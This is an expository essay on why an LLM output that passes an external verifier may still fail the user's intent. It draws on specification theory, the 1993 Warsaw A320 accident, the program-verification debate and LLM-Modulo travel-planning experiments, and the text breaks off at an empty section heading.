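# Whether Passing an External Verifier Guarantees That a Solution Is Useful

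## What an external verifier guarantees

An external verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed solution and is separate from the system that produced it. For example, a test suite runs a program on chosen inputs, a plan validator simulates a plan action by action, and a proof checker goes through a proof line by line. Verifiers have become more important since large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, began to write programs, plans and proofs. An LLM can produce a solution that reads well but is wrong, and a verifier can catch the error without anyone having to trust the model.

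Every verifier tests a solution against a specification, which is a written, checkable statement of what counts as acceptable. The person who asked for the solution also has an intent, which is what they want the solution to achieve, whether or not they have written it down.

A solution can pass an external verifier without being useful to the user. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. The user may want to keep one copy of each value, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4], or to drop every value that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. LLMs typically answer with a one-line Python function that does the first. A correct verifier will accept this function if the specification describes the first reading and reject it if the specification describes the second.

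Lahiri also writes the second reading as a postcondition, a condition that the output must meet whenever the function finishes. Every element of the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every element that occurs exactly once in the input must appear in the result. This is precise enough for a machine to check, and it settles which of the two readings applies. However, it does not fix the order of the result or limit how often a value may appear in it. For the input above, both [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4] meet the postcondition, so a function for removing duplicates could pass the check and still return a duplicate.

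A verifier is sound if it accepts only solutions that meet its specification. For a verifier V, a specification S and a candidate solution x, the guarantee is:

*If V is sound with respect to S, and V accepts x, then x meets S.*

The implication holds in only one direction, so a sound verifier may reject solutions that satisfy the specification S. Even a verifier that rejects everything is sound, though useless. The guarantee also assumes that V is sound, which someone has to establish by other means. Finally, it takes S as given, so it holds even if S was written carelessly and doesn't capture what the user intended.

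Soundness is also a stronger property than a good track record because it covers every candidate, including those nobody has tried. An LLM judge therefore does not count as a sound verifier, however well it scores. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes checking by LLM as accessible but without formal soundness guarantees, and notes that a model that generates an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked for a critique.

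### Tests, plan validators and proof checkers

What a verifier's acceptance guarantees depends on the kind of verifier. A test suite compares a program's output with the expected output on finitely many inputs. If the only test of the duplicate-removing function is that [1,2,3] should return [1,2,3], then a program that keeps one copy of each repeated number passes, and so does a program that removes every copy. Adding a test that [1,2,3,2,4] should return [1,3,4] makes the keep-one-copy program fail. But a program that stores these two answers and returns an empty list for every other input would pass both tests. A test suite is therefore a sound verifier of a narrow specification (these inputs give these outputs) but an unsound verifier of the broad one people usually have in mind (every input gives the right output). Runtime checks go somewhat further, as Lahiri notes, because they evaluate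 a condition such as the postcondition every time the program runs in use. But they detect a violation only once it happens.

Plan validators work on a model of the world. Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines the types of objects, the possible relations between them and the available actions, each with preconditions (what must hold before the action) and effects (what holds after it). A task file adds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) give the example of moving a package from Paris to London by truck, where the plan is to load the package, drive and unload it.

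According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), the standard validator, VAL, accepts a plan if it is executable from the initial state and satisfies all the goal propositions. A plan is executable if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes. VAL checks the whole plan, unlike a test suite, which checks only a sample of cases. But it checks the plan only against the world described in the domain file. In the delivery example, a truck can drive between connected cities, and VAL treats Paris and London as connected if the file lists them as connected. VAL also accepts wasteful plans. A plan that moves blocks back and forth for no reason is still valid if it ends with the right tower, so *Analysis of Optimality* separately measures how far the cost of each valid plan exceeds the lowest possible cost.

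A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms and from statements already proved. For software, the theorem is that a program meets its specification on all possible inputs, which for the duplicate-removing function means infinitely many lists. This is the widest coverage of the three. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes a common pattern in research on LLM-written programs, in which a trusted external verifier guarantees correctness by checking the program against one specification. But a proof doesn't establish which reading of the specification is the right one. A programmer could validly prove the keep-one-copy program correct against the first specification and the drop-repeats program correct against the second.

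### Verification and validation

Systems engineers call the two questions conflated in the example verification and validation. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 formulation, in which verification answers "am I building the product right?" and validation answers "am I building the right product?" SEBoK's *System Verification*, an entry in an online systems engineering reference, defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements. NASA makes the same distinction. Verifying a product means proving that it complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validating it means showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment and meets the customer's expectations.

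Tool names do not always follow this usage. VAL is called a plan validator, but it performs verification, because it checks the plan against a domain file and goal that it takes as given. Test suites and proof checkers also perform verification when they run against a fixed specification. Validation needs some access to what the user wants. Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle, or independent source of right answers, for specifications.

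### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed an architecture that rests on external verifiers, which they call critics. A hard critic checks correctness. A soft critic checks such things as style, how easily people can understand a plan, or how well it fits their preferences. The authors named the architecture the LLM-Modulo framework, and it works as a loop:

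1. The LLM receives a problem specification, which it may have helped the user to complete.
2. The LLM generates a candidate plan.
3. A reformulator, often the LLM again, converts the candidate into the format that each critic needs. A critic of timing, for instance, may need a timeline.
4. The critics examine the candidate. Hard critics may check whether each action is possible when its turn comes, whether the timing works and whether resources suffice, or they may run unit tests. For PDDL problems VAL can do this job. An LLM may serve as a soft critic.
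5. A critic that rejects the candidate returns feedback, which can range from a bare "no, try again" to a list of every error or a suggested repair. A controller merges the feedback into a new prompt.
6. The LLM generates the next candidate, and the critics examine that one. The system releases a candidate only when all the hard critics accept it.

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, ran the loop on several scheduling tasks, including travel itineraries, with a limit of ten rounds. In the simplest task, the LLM has to find a slot of between half an hour and an hour for a meeting of several people. One critic checks the format of the answer, and another checks whether the slot clashes with anybody's schedule. GPT-4o answered 56.1% of 1,000 cases correctly when prompted directly, and 83.3% with the loop. The second critic establishes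 that a slot clashes with none of the schedules in the problem. It would still pass a slot that starts an hour after an attendee lands from a night flight if the attendee had not entered the flight in the calendar.

Kambhampati and colleagues rely on the critics for soundness, meaning that any solution the system releases meets the specification. Even if nine out of ten candidates from the LLM are nonsense, the hard critics reject those nine. The quality of the LLM affects how often the loop produces an answer, which they call completeness, but not whether a released answer meets the specification. The argument doesn't depend on how the LLM works, so it still holds if the model changes. Critics are also easier to combine than solvers, the programs that search for solutions themselves, so a designer can add a constraint by adding a critic.

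The list of hard critics is therefore the specification. If the critics check conditions S₁ to Sₙ, a released plan is guaranteed to meet those conditions but not any others. This is why Gundawar and colleagues require "a complete set of sound verifiers". Whether a critic is sound is a technical question about its code and the condition it checks, but completeness depends on everything the user cares about, which inspecting the code cannot settle. These experiments could not test completeness because the researchers used the benchmarks' own evaluation code as critics. Plans were released and scored by the same standard, so the results cannot show how often a user would have been unhappy with an accepted plan.

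The wording of the guarantee varies accordingly. Gundawar and colleagues describe every output as "guaranteed correct" in their abstract, and later as "deemed correct by the critics". Kambhampati and colleagues write that a plan which has passed VAL is "guaranteed correct by its model". They also compare the critics to the specialists who review plans for space missions, each of whom can at best certify that they have no objection from their own point of view. The narrower wordings are accurate, because a plan that is correct by its model is correct in the world to the extent that the model is accurate.

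### What has changed since 2024

The case for the loop in 2024 also rested on the claim that LLMs can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Kambhampati and colleagues reported that only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, the best model in their earlier tests, were executable and reached the goal. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to graph-colouring problems, the results got worse, because it failed to recognise correct answers and abandoned them.

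This claim about ability soon became outdated, and members of the same group published the first revision within months. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early example of a model that reasons at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of 600 problems in Blocksworld, a standard planning domain that involves rearranging stacks of blocks, but only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. Corrêa and colleagues later gave newer models 360 fresh tasks, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the strongest conventional planner in the comparison solved 234, though the conventional planners needed only a tiny fraction of the computing power. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings.

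The claim about self-checking needs revision too. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro criticise its own Blocksworld plans by checking each action's preconditions and writing down the resulting state. With a majority vote over five critiques, accuracy on problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. With feedback from the external verifier VAL instead, accuracy was 91.5%, only slightly higher. The gap was wider on problems with up to seven blocks, where the researchers used a single critique instead of a vote. Accuracy there was 79.5% with self-critique and 92.7% with VAL. The most common remaining error was the model accepting a wrong plan.

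A sound verifier rules out this error, and on this point the 2024 position still stands. Corrêa and colleagues ran every LLM-generated plan through VAL and discarded those that failed, since nobody can tell from a high success rate which plans are bad. Valmeekam and colleagues put o1-preview in a loop with a sound verifier, and its score on the larger Blocksworld problems rose from 23.6% to 98.2%. Such a loop ends in a released solution more often when the generator is better, but with a strong or weak generator, the verifier guarantees only that the solution meets S.

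Suppose the person who wanted the duplicates gone had asked a coding agent, an LLM that writes and runs programs on its own. The agent writes a function and some checks, runs the checks and reports that they all passed. Even if the report is true, the function may follow the wrong reading of the request. Every program meets some specification, if only the one that describes what it happens to do, so a user who never saw the specification S learns little from being told that the function meets S.

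## The steps between a passed check and a useful result

A program that meets S helps the user only if meeting S brings about something the user wanted. Suppose the integers in the list are customer numbers, and the user wants to remove duplicates before printing one letter for each number. S requires the output to contain every number from the input exactly once and nothing else, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets S. The user wants each customer to get one letter, but that happens only if no customer has two numbers. Someone who opened two accounts will get two letters, even though the program is correct on every possible list. If the aim was to save postage, the user may be disappointed even when every customer gets one letter, because a couple at the same address still get one each.

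### From the specification to the intent

In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how these descriptions fit together. Jackson presented the idea in a 1995 lecture, *The World and the Machine*, and they developed it more fully in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) defines a requirement R as a condition on the environment, the part of the world where the program will have its effects. A specification S covers only the events and states that the program and the environment share at the boundary between them. Customers usually care about things some way beyond that boundary, such as who receives a letter.

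World assumptions, K, fill the gap. They describe how the environment behaves whatever the program does. (Jackson writes E for them in this paper.) The relation between the three is:

*S, K ⊢ R*

The sign ⊢ means that R follows from S and K by logic alone, without any further facts about the world. An accepted solution x therefore serves the user if all of the following hold:

1. x meets S.
2. K is true, and S and K together entail R.
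3. Achieving R gives the user what they intended.

A proof of correctness covers only line 1. The program and S are both written in formal languages, so a machine can compare them. A proof checker could also check the entailment in line 2 if somebody wrote K and R down formally, but it could not check that K is true. In the example, K is the claim that no customer has two numbers, and checking it means going through the customer records. The intent in line 3 may not be written down.

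Jackson's example of a lift shows how K enters the deduction. R is that the lift car should rise to a given floor and stop there. The program can't observe the car directly. It can only switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, which comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below floor level. After the motor goes off, the car rises another 8 inches. So if S requires the program to switch off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brakes wear until the car coasts for 12 inches, it will stop almost four inches too high, even though the program still meets S and a proof that it does is still valid.

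The same applies to plans, where K includes the claim that the domain file describes the world correctly.

K can also fail because its words don't refer to what people think they do. In Jackson's example, a control panel indicator contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant by indicating that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator reflected whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve, so it was reliable only as long as the valve responded to the magnet. Jackson's remedy is to build every description from a small set of terms that people can recognise reliably in the world, and to write down the rule for recognising each one. He expects this to reduce the error but not remove it, because the world is informal and every rule has hard cases. The claim that a system will satisfy its requirements can't be more accurate than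 the match between those terms and the world.

Line 3 raises a different problem, which is how far to follow the user's reasons. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) derives the software for a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The requirements are that nobody must enter without paying and that anyone who has paid can enter. The software can't detect entries, but it can detect when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It therefore relies on the assumptions that visitors cannot enter without pushing the barrier and cannot push it while it is locked. A child who climbed over the barrier would violate the first assumption and make K false.

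But Jackson and Zave also ask whether the requirement is about the turnstile, the admission of visitors, the zoo's profits or the profits of the company that owns the zoo. If it is about profits, perhaps the developers should recommend free entry, or the sale of the land. Jackson and Zave settle the matter by listing the events that the requirement may mention, and they leave the choice of requirement to the customer. This makes R definite, but R may still be the wrong thing to ask for. If the customer chooses badly, the zoo can lose money even though the turnstile works.

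### Reverse thrust and the Warsaw landing

Jackson illustrated a false K with reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forwards. Reverse thrust in flight would be catastrophic, so the software must prevent it. In the version that Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) teach at the University of Waterloo, R is that reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software can't detect this directly, but it receives pulses from a sensor on the wheels. The obvious S is to enable reverse thrust if and only if pulses arrive. To get from this S to R, K must state that pulses arrive exactly when the wheels are turning, and that the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. But on a wet runway, tyres can aquaplane, sliding on a layer of water without turning. K is then false, and the software keeps reverse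 thrust disabled when the pilots need it, even though it meets S.

The real accident was more complicated. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 arriving from Frankfurt ran off the end of the runway in Warsaw during heavy rain. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the thrust reversers did not depend on wheel rotation at all. They deployed only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, and compressing one took a load of at least 6,300 kg. Wheel speed mattered for the ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after touchdown. The spoilers could deploy either when both shock absorbers were compressed or when the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. For the reversers, the chain was roughly this:

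| | In general | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| R | The effect wanted in the world | The crew can use reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is on the runway |
| S | What the software must do | Let the reversers deploy, when selected, if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed |
| K | What must be true of the world | Both shock absorbers are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the runway |

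K was false for about nine seconds. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots had added about 20 knots to their approach speed. They also had a strong tailwind. The aircraft was banked slightly to the right when its right main gear touched the runway 770 metres from the threshold. At that speed the wings still produced a lot of lift, which kept weight off the landing gear. The left shock absorber did not compress far enough until the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. By then the reverser levers had been at full for about five seconds, and the crew had no way to override the logic. The spoilers and reversers then began to work, but the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died.

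Only one direction of K failed. Compressed shock absorbers still meant that the aircraft was on the ground, so the protection against reverse thrust in flight was intact. The converse, that an aircraft on the runway would have both shock absorbers compressed, turned out to be false.

According to O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from the textbook *Software Engineering*, the inquiry showed that the braking software had worked as specified. The main text of the accident report does not put it that way, but its second-by-second timeline is consistent with this, since the systems responded once the left shock absorber compressed. A proof that the software met S would have been valid, but it would not have changed the landing.

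The false assumption was one of several factors in the accident. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was 18 knots at touchdown, against a limit of 10, and the crew could still have broken off the landing and tried again. The investigators added that design features of the aircraft had limited the use of the brakes, and that the operations manual contained too little about how extra speed lengthens a landing. The aircraft travelled 755 metres during the nine seconds, and the investigators calculated that it would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop. Braking earlier would have saved less than the full 755 metres, because the aircraft would have been moving faster when braking began.

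The pilots were also misled, because the contact on the right gear gave them the impression that both gears were down. The logic of the brakes was also hard to learn from the documentation. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the crew manual's description of the braking systems into formal diagrams, which helped him find ambiguities and gaps in the description.

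Afterwards the investigators recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override would change the requirement, because the crew could then use reverse thrust whenever they judged it necessary. So the same accident can count as a false K or a misstated R, depending on what you think the designers should have wanted. Any calculation that uses these categories has to allow for this overlap.

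### Adding up the chances of failure

Consider only solutions that the verifier has accepted, and suppose someone has established that S and K entail R. Three things can then go wrong:

- V: the verifier erred, and x does not meet S.
- W: the world assumptions K are false.
- M: R misstates the intent, so that achieving R would not serve the user.

If none of these happens, x meets S and K is true, so R is achieved, and achieving R serves the user. Every failure therefore involves at least one of V, W and M. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so:

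*P(failure) ≤ P(V) + P(W) + P(M)*

The bound holds whether or not the events are independent, and even when they overlap, as they arguably did at Warsaw. If the entailment is in doubt, the bound needs a separate term for it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier errs on 0.1% of accepted solutions, K is false for 5% of them, and R misstates the intent for 20%. The chance of failure is at most 25.1%, and a perfect verifier would lower that bound to 25%. If the events are independent and any one of them causes failure, the exact figures are about 24.08% and 24%. Either way, the user would hardly notice the difference. Halving the chance that R misstates the intent would lower the bound to 15.1%, an improvement 100 times as large as the one from a perfect verifier.

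The true rate can be far below this upper bound, because a false K often does no harm. If an A320 lands lightly on a long, dry runway, nine seconds without reverse thrust may not matter. A program written to a mistaken requirement may also happen to do what the user wanted. Measuring how often accepted solutions fail requires comparing them with what users wanted.

Verifiers still matter in this example, although eliminating the last 0.001 chance of error from a very good one would help little. GPT-4o, prompted directly, failed the calendar task in 43.9% of the cases that Gundawar and colleagues gave it. Without a verifier, 0.439 would replace 0.001, and the bound would rise from 0.251 to 0.689.

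P(V) also depends on the proportion of candidates that meet S. Suppose a system generates 100,000 candidates, of which 1,000 meet S. The verifier accepts all 1,000, and it wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the other 99,000. Then 99 of the 1,099 accepted solutions, or 9%, are bad. This share is much higher than the verifier's 0.1% error rate on bad candidates because most candidates are bad. A sound verifier would be very useful here because it would reduce the 9% to zero.

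### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists and philosophers argued about each of these terms long before language models could write programs. The best-known debate began with *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof by reading it, explaining it to colleagues, looking for simpler versions and using the result in other work, which tends to expose errors. Proofs about programs, in their view, don't get this scrutiny because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to read. They gave the hypothetical example of a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They thought the programmer would have little reason to believe it.

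For the bound, this is mainly an argument that P(V) is larger than it looks. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on proofs about programs, replied the same year that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, and that no vote can change this. He was right about what a proof is, but De Millo and his co-authors were asking why anyone should believe that a particular text is one. Proof checkers have since provided a better answer. A checker such as Lean relies on a small core program that tests every step, so readers who have good reason to trust the core don't have to follow the 20,000 lines. The core is short enough for many people to study, and worth studying because every proof depends on it. In *Social Processes, Program Verification and All That* (2009), Andrea Asperti, Herman Geuvers and Raja Natarajan accepted that proofs and programs develop through social processes,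 but argued that formal verification can support this collaboration rather than oppose it.

Another argument in the 1979 paper has held up better. People start with an informal idea of what they want from a program, but the program itself is formal, so someone has to make an informal transition from one to the other. No proof checker removes that step. Using one only changes what people need to read, from the proof to the statement it proves.

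*The Limits of Correctness* (1985), by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, opens with a false alarm from October 1960. The American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles, but its radar had picked up the rising moon. The designers had not allowed for the moon, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm.

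Smith's general point is that a program works with a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. A proof relates the program to a specification written in terms of that model. It doesn't show that the model matches the world, and a second proof couldn't either, because it would need a model of its own. Smith therefore thought "correctness" was a misleading word for consistency between two descriptions. But the program acts on the world itself, including the parts the model omits.

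This establishes that nobody can prove K the way one proves a theorem. It doesn't mean that all models are equally bad, or that nobody can tell a good one from a poor one. Jackson agreed that the environment is informal but still offered a method for reducing the error. Engineers can also measure how far a lift coasts, or test an aircraft's landing gear on wet runways. Such tests can miss rare conditions. The aircraft that crashed in Warsaw had already completed 6,721 flight cycles. But when a test on the real machine fails, it can expose a false K that no proof from K would reveal.

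The philosopher of science James Fetzer made the most sweeping claim. He argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract structure, from a program running on a physical machine, which causes things to happen. One can prove theorems about an algorithm, or about a program on an abstract machine whose behaviour is fixed by definition. A conclusion about a physical machine also needs premises about how its chips, compiler and other parts behave. Experience can support these premises but can't prove them, and the conclusion is no more certain than they are.

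The article caused an uproar. Ten computer scientists, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, protested in a joint letter in 1989 that Fetzer had misrepresented the aims of the field. John Dobson and Brian Randell responded with *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989). Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about the Viper microprocessor, came close to Fetzer's position. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), she wrote that a proof relates descriptions of a device, and that one cannot prove anything about the physical device or the designers' intention.

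If specialists already accepted Fetzer's point, he had refuted a claim that few of them made. His article was still useful because people who buy or use verified systems are not specialists, and "proved correct" sounds to them like a promise about the machine. The same warning applies to "guaranteed correct" in descriptions of LLM systems.

Fetzer's argument gives no reason to stop verifying programs. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that the dispute is part of a much older question about how mathematics applies to the world. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about a model, with assumptions about steel that no theorem proves. The calculation is still worth doing because it rules out one way the bridge could fall down. A proof about a program likewise rules out one way the program could fail, for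 every input the specification covers. Fetzer's argument shows that P(W) can never be exactly zero, but it doesn't estimate the probability. The case for verification depends on whether P(W) is closer to one in ten or one in a million. Defects found in verified systems offer some evidence of its size.

Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, accepted that the guarantee stops at the specification. His *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1989) describes the specification as a firewall between the "correctness problem" and the "pleasantness problem", which are roughly the concerns of verification and validation, respectively. He wanted computing science to concentrate on correctness and leave pleasantness to others.

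Jackson objects to this division in *Engineering and Software Engineering* because he considers software and the world it acts on inseparable. The developers of a radiotherapy system, for example, have to know how staff position and restrain patients, and whether staff ever mistake one patient for another. If the developers don't know that such mix-ups happen, their software can deliver exactly the prescribed dose to the wrong person.

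## How a specification misses the intent: the case of planning

Planning research makes it easier to see how a specification can miss something as important as a patient mix-up, because several benchmarks turn an ordinary request into an explicit list of checks. Anyone can compare that list with what a person making the request would want.

### Accepted plans and wanted plans

Let A be the set of solutions that the verifier accepts, and U the set that the user would accept. Passing the verifier guarantees a useful solution only if every member of A is also in U:

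*A ⊆ U*

A false acceptance is a solution that the verifier accepts but that isn't useful (in A but outside U), and a false rejection is a useful solution that it rejects (in U but outside A). Even if the verifier is sound, whether every accepted solution is useful (A lies inside U) depends on how well the specification S was written.

Here U contains the plans that the user would accept if they knew how those plans would turn out. This condition is needed because a traveller may like an itinerary on paper and regret it on the first evening. A plan that goes wrong because of a false assumption about the world is therefore outside U, however good it looked.

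Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, similarly define the intent behind a request for a program as the set of all programs that would satisfy the user. They point out that no procedure can test directly whether a program belongs to this set, because only the user knows what is in it, and the user may be unable to read the program. They expect the specification to admit every program in the set and some others, because requests leave things out. One of their examples is "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b", addressed to a system that configures remote computers. This could mean copying the file within the remote computer, from the controlling computer to the remote one, or from the remote computer to the controlling one. The researchers meant the first, but all six LLMs they tried wrote code that did the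 second.

The condition A ⊆ U is strict. If A contains a million plans and one of them is outside U, the guarantee fails, though few users would ever notice. Users notice the proportion of released plans that they don't want, which depends on the two sets and on which members of A the generator tends to produce.

### Five errors in one travel request

Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, give an example of a request from a travel benchmark. One person wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach, from 13 to 15 March 2022, on a budget of $1,400. Suppose the traveller wants a rest by the sea and cannot climb stairs. The specification could go wrong in at least five ways:

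| Error | What the specification contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The trip runs from 13 to 15 March | The verifier accepts a plan that arrives at 11 p.m. on the 13th and leaves at 6 a.m. on the 15th |
| Too strong | The total cost is at most $1,400 | The verifier rejects a much better plan for $1,410, which she would gladly have paid |
| Wrong goal | Each day includes at least four attractions | Every accepted plan keeps her too busy to rest |
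| Omission | Nothing about stairs | The verifier accepts a third-floor room in a building without a lift |
| Out of date | All flights appear in last month's timetable | The verifier accepts a flight that the airline has since dropped |

Every error is either a false acceptance, where a plan is in A but not in U, or a false rejection, where a plan is in U but not in A. The date condition and the missing condition on stairs cause false acceptances, and the budget condition causes false rejections. The condition on attractions causes both, and may leave A and U with no plan in common. U can also change after the specification is written, because the timetable changes or because the traveller's needs do. If she decides to bring a friend, an itinerary for one person no longer helps her, even though every flight still runs.

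The five errors need different repairs. Anyone who sees the 11 p.m. arrival can tighten the condition on dates. An omission is harder to find because no line of the specification is wrong. An inspector could confirm that the code for every check matches its label and still not notice that no check covers stairs.

False rejections don't break the guarantee, since A ⊆ U still holds if A is too small or even empty, but they do deprive the user of good plans. *TripTailor* (2025), which compares generated itineraries with real ones, notes that plans slightly over budget can still be high quality.

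The evaluation code for a meeting-scheduling benchmark compared each answer with a single stored solution, although some problems had several valid slots. Gundawar and colleagues noticed this while testing the LLM-Modulo loop on scheduling tasks, and changed the code to accept every valid slot.

### Why a list of checks can veto a plan but not certify it

Suppose there are n critics, and let Cᵢ be the set of plans that critic i accepts. The loop releases a plan only if every critic accepts it, so A is the overlap of all these sets:

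*A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ*

A condition is necessary if every plan the user wants meets it (U ⊆ Cᵢ). A plan that fails a necessary condition is outside U, so the critic is right to veto it. For example, a plan that leaves the traveller without a bed on the second night is bad whatever its other merits.

If all n conditions are necessary, every useful plan is accepted (U ⊆ A). But the guarantee needs the converse, that every accepted plan is useful (A ⊆ U), which holds only if the conditions are jointly sufficient. Each new critic can remove unwanted plans from A, so a longer list of necessary conditions is never worse. However, we can't tell from the list alone when it is complete.

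Kambhampati and colleagues describe this situation well when they remark that critics of a NASA mission plan can at best issue "no objection" certificates. If ten specialists have no objection, none of them has found a fault in their own area. It doesn't follow that the plan is a good use of the spacecraft, unless one of them had the job of judging that.

Gundawar and colleagues also used the task of planning meetings with friends, where the aim is to meet as many friends as possible in the time available. But apart from a format check, the only critic checks that each friend is free at the planned time and place and that the traveller can be there. A plan to meet one friend can pass this critic even if the traveller could have met five.

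For some tasks, a list of checks is sufficient. In the 24 puzzle, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. People only want a solution to follow the rules and reach 24, so a verifier that checks the arithmetic can certify it. Blocksworld is similar if the user only cares about the final arrangement of blocks. Planning a trip is different because a traveller can have any number of wishes and may notice some of them only when a plan goes against them.

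### The travel experiments

The request for a trip to Myrtle Beach comes from TravelPlanner, which Jian Xie and colleagues published in 2024. The benchmark consists of requests in ordinary English, data on flights, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, and a program that scores itineraries. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), the program applies eight commonsense constraints and five hard constraints, and a plan passes only if it satisfies all 13. The hard constraints come from the request, and *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) lists them as budget, house rules such as no smoking, room type, cuisine and transport. The commonsense constraints cover things that travellers usually leave unsaid, such as variety in restaurants.

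Satisfying all 13 constraints is much harder than satisfying most of them. In tests by Gundawar and colleagues, plans that GPT-4-Turbo wrote without critics satisfied 84.9% of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 25.6% of the plans satisfied all of them. That is close to the roughly 27% (0.849⁸) expected if a plan had an independent 84.9% chance of passing each of eight checks. Only 4.4% of the plans also satisfied the hard constraints.

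Kambhampati and colleagues reported early results for the LLM-Modulo loop on this benchmark. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best prompting methods had a pass rate of 0.7%, and the loop improved on the baselines about sixfold within ten rounds. Six times 0.7% is only 4.2%, so the large multiple partly reflects the low starting point.

The fuller case study by Gundawar and colleagues covered 180 requests. The researchers put the relevant travel data in the prompt, so the model didn't have to look anything up. They turned the benchmark's constraints into critics and added a critic for the format. The pass rate rose from 0% to 5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 4.4% to 20.6% (8 plans to 37) with GPT-4-Turbo.

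The researchers also ran the loop with some of the critics removed, which gives a rare measurement of how often plans that meet an incomplete specification fail a fuller one. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and only the commonsense critics, the plans for 30 of 180 requests (16.7%) satisfied all the commonsense constraints, but only 5 of those plans (2.8% of requests) also satisfied the hard constraints. The other 25 failed, for example by exceeding the budget or breaking a house rule. The researchers could count these failures because they had removed the critics themselves, but nobody can make the same count for conditions that are missing from the full list of 13.

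In later tests by Gundawar and colleagues, GPT-4o's pass rate on TravelPlanner rose from 8.3% to 23.9%. The critics were the benchmark's own evaluation code, so the 23.9% measures how often GPT-4o found a plan that passed this code within ten rounds, not how satisfied travellers would be. The human score of 100%, which the researchers quote from the benchmark's creators, also shows only that people can write plans that pass the code, not that people would be happy with every plan that does.

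One exchange in the appendix shows how far a specification can be from the intent. For the trip to Myrtle Beach, GPT-4o-mini chose a "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute", with Myrtle Beach as its location. Pratt Institute is in New York City, but the critics objected to the room only because the stay was shorter than the minimum number of nights. The sample itinerary in the prompt similarly gives a traveller visiting Charlotte a room in Bushwick, another part of Brooklyn. Apparently the benchmark's data assign some rooms to the wrong cities. This does no harm in a simulation, which only checks whether the plan agrees with the data, but a real traveller with that booking would have nowhere to stay in Myrtle Beach.

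*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) reports that solver-based methods soon solved TravelPlanner, so low pass rates are no longer the main obstacle on this benchmark. But even a perfect pass rate doesn't show how many of a system's plans are in U.

### What people think of generated itineraries

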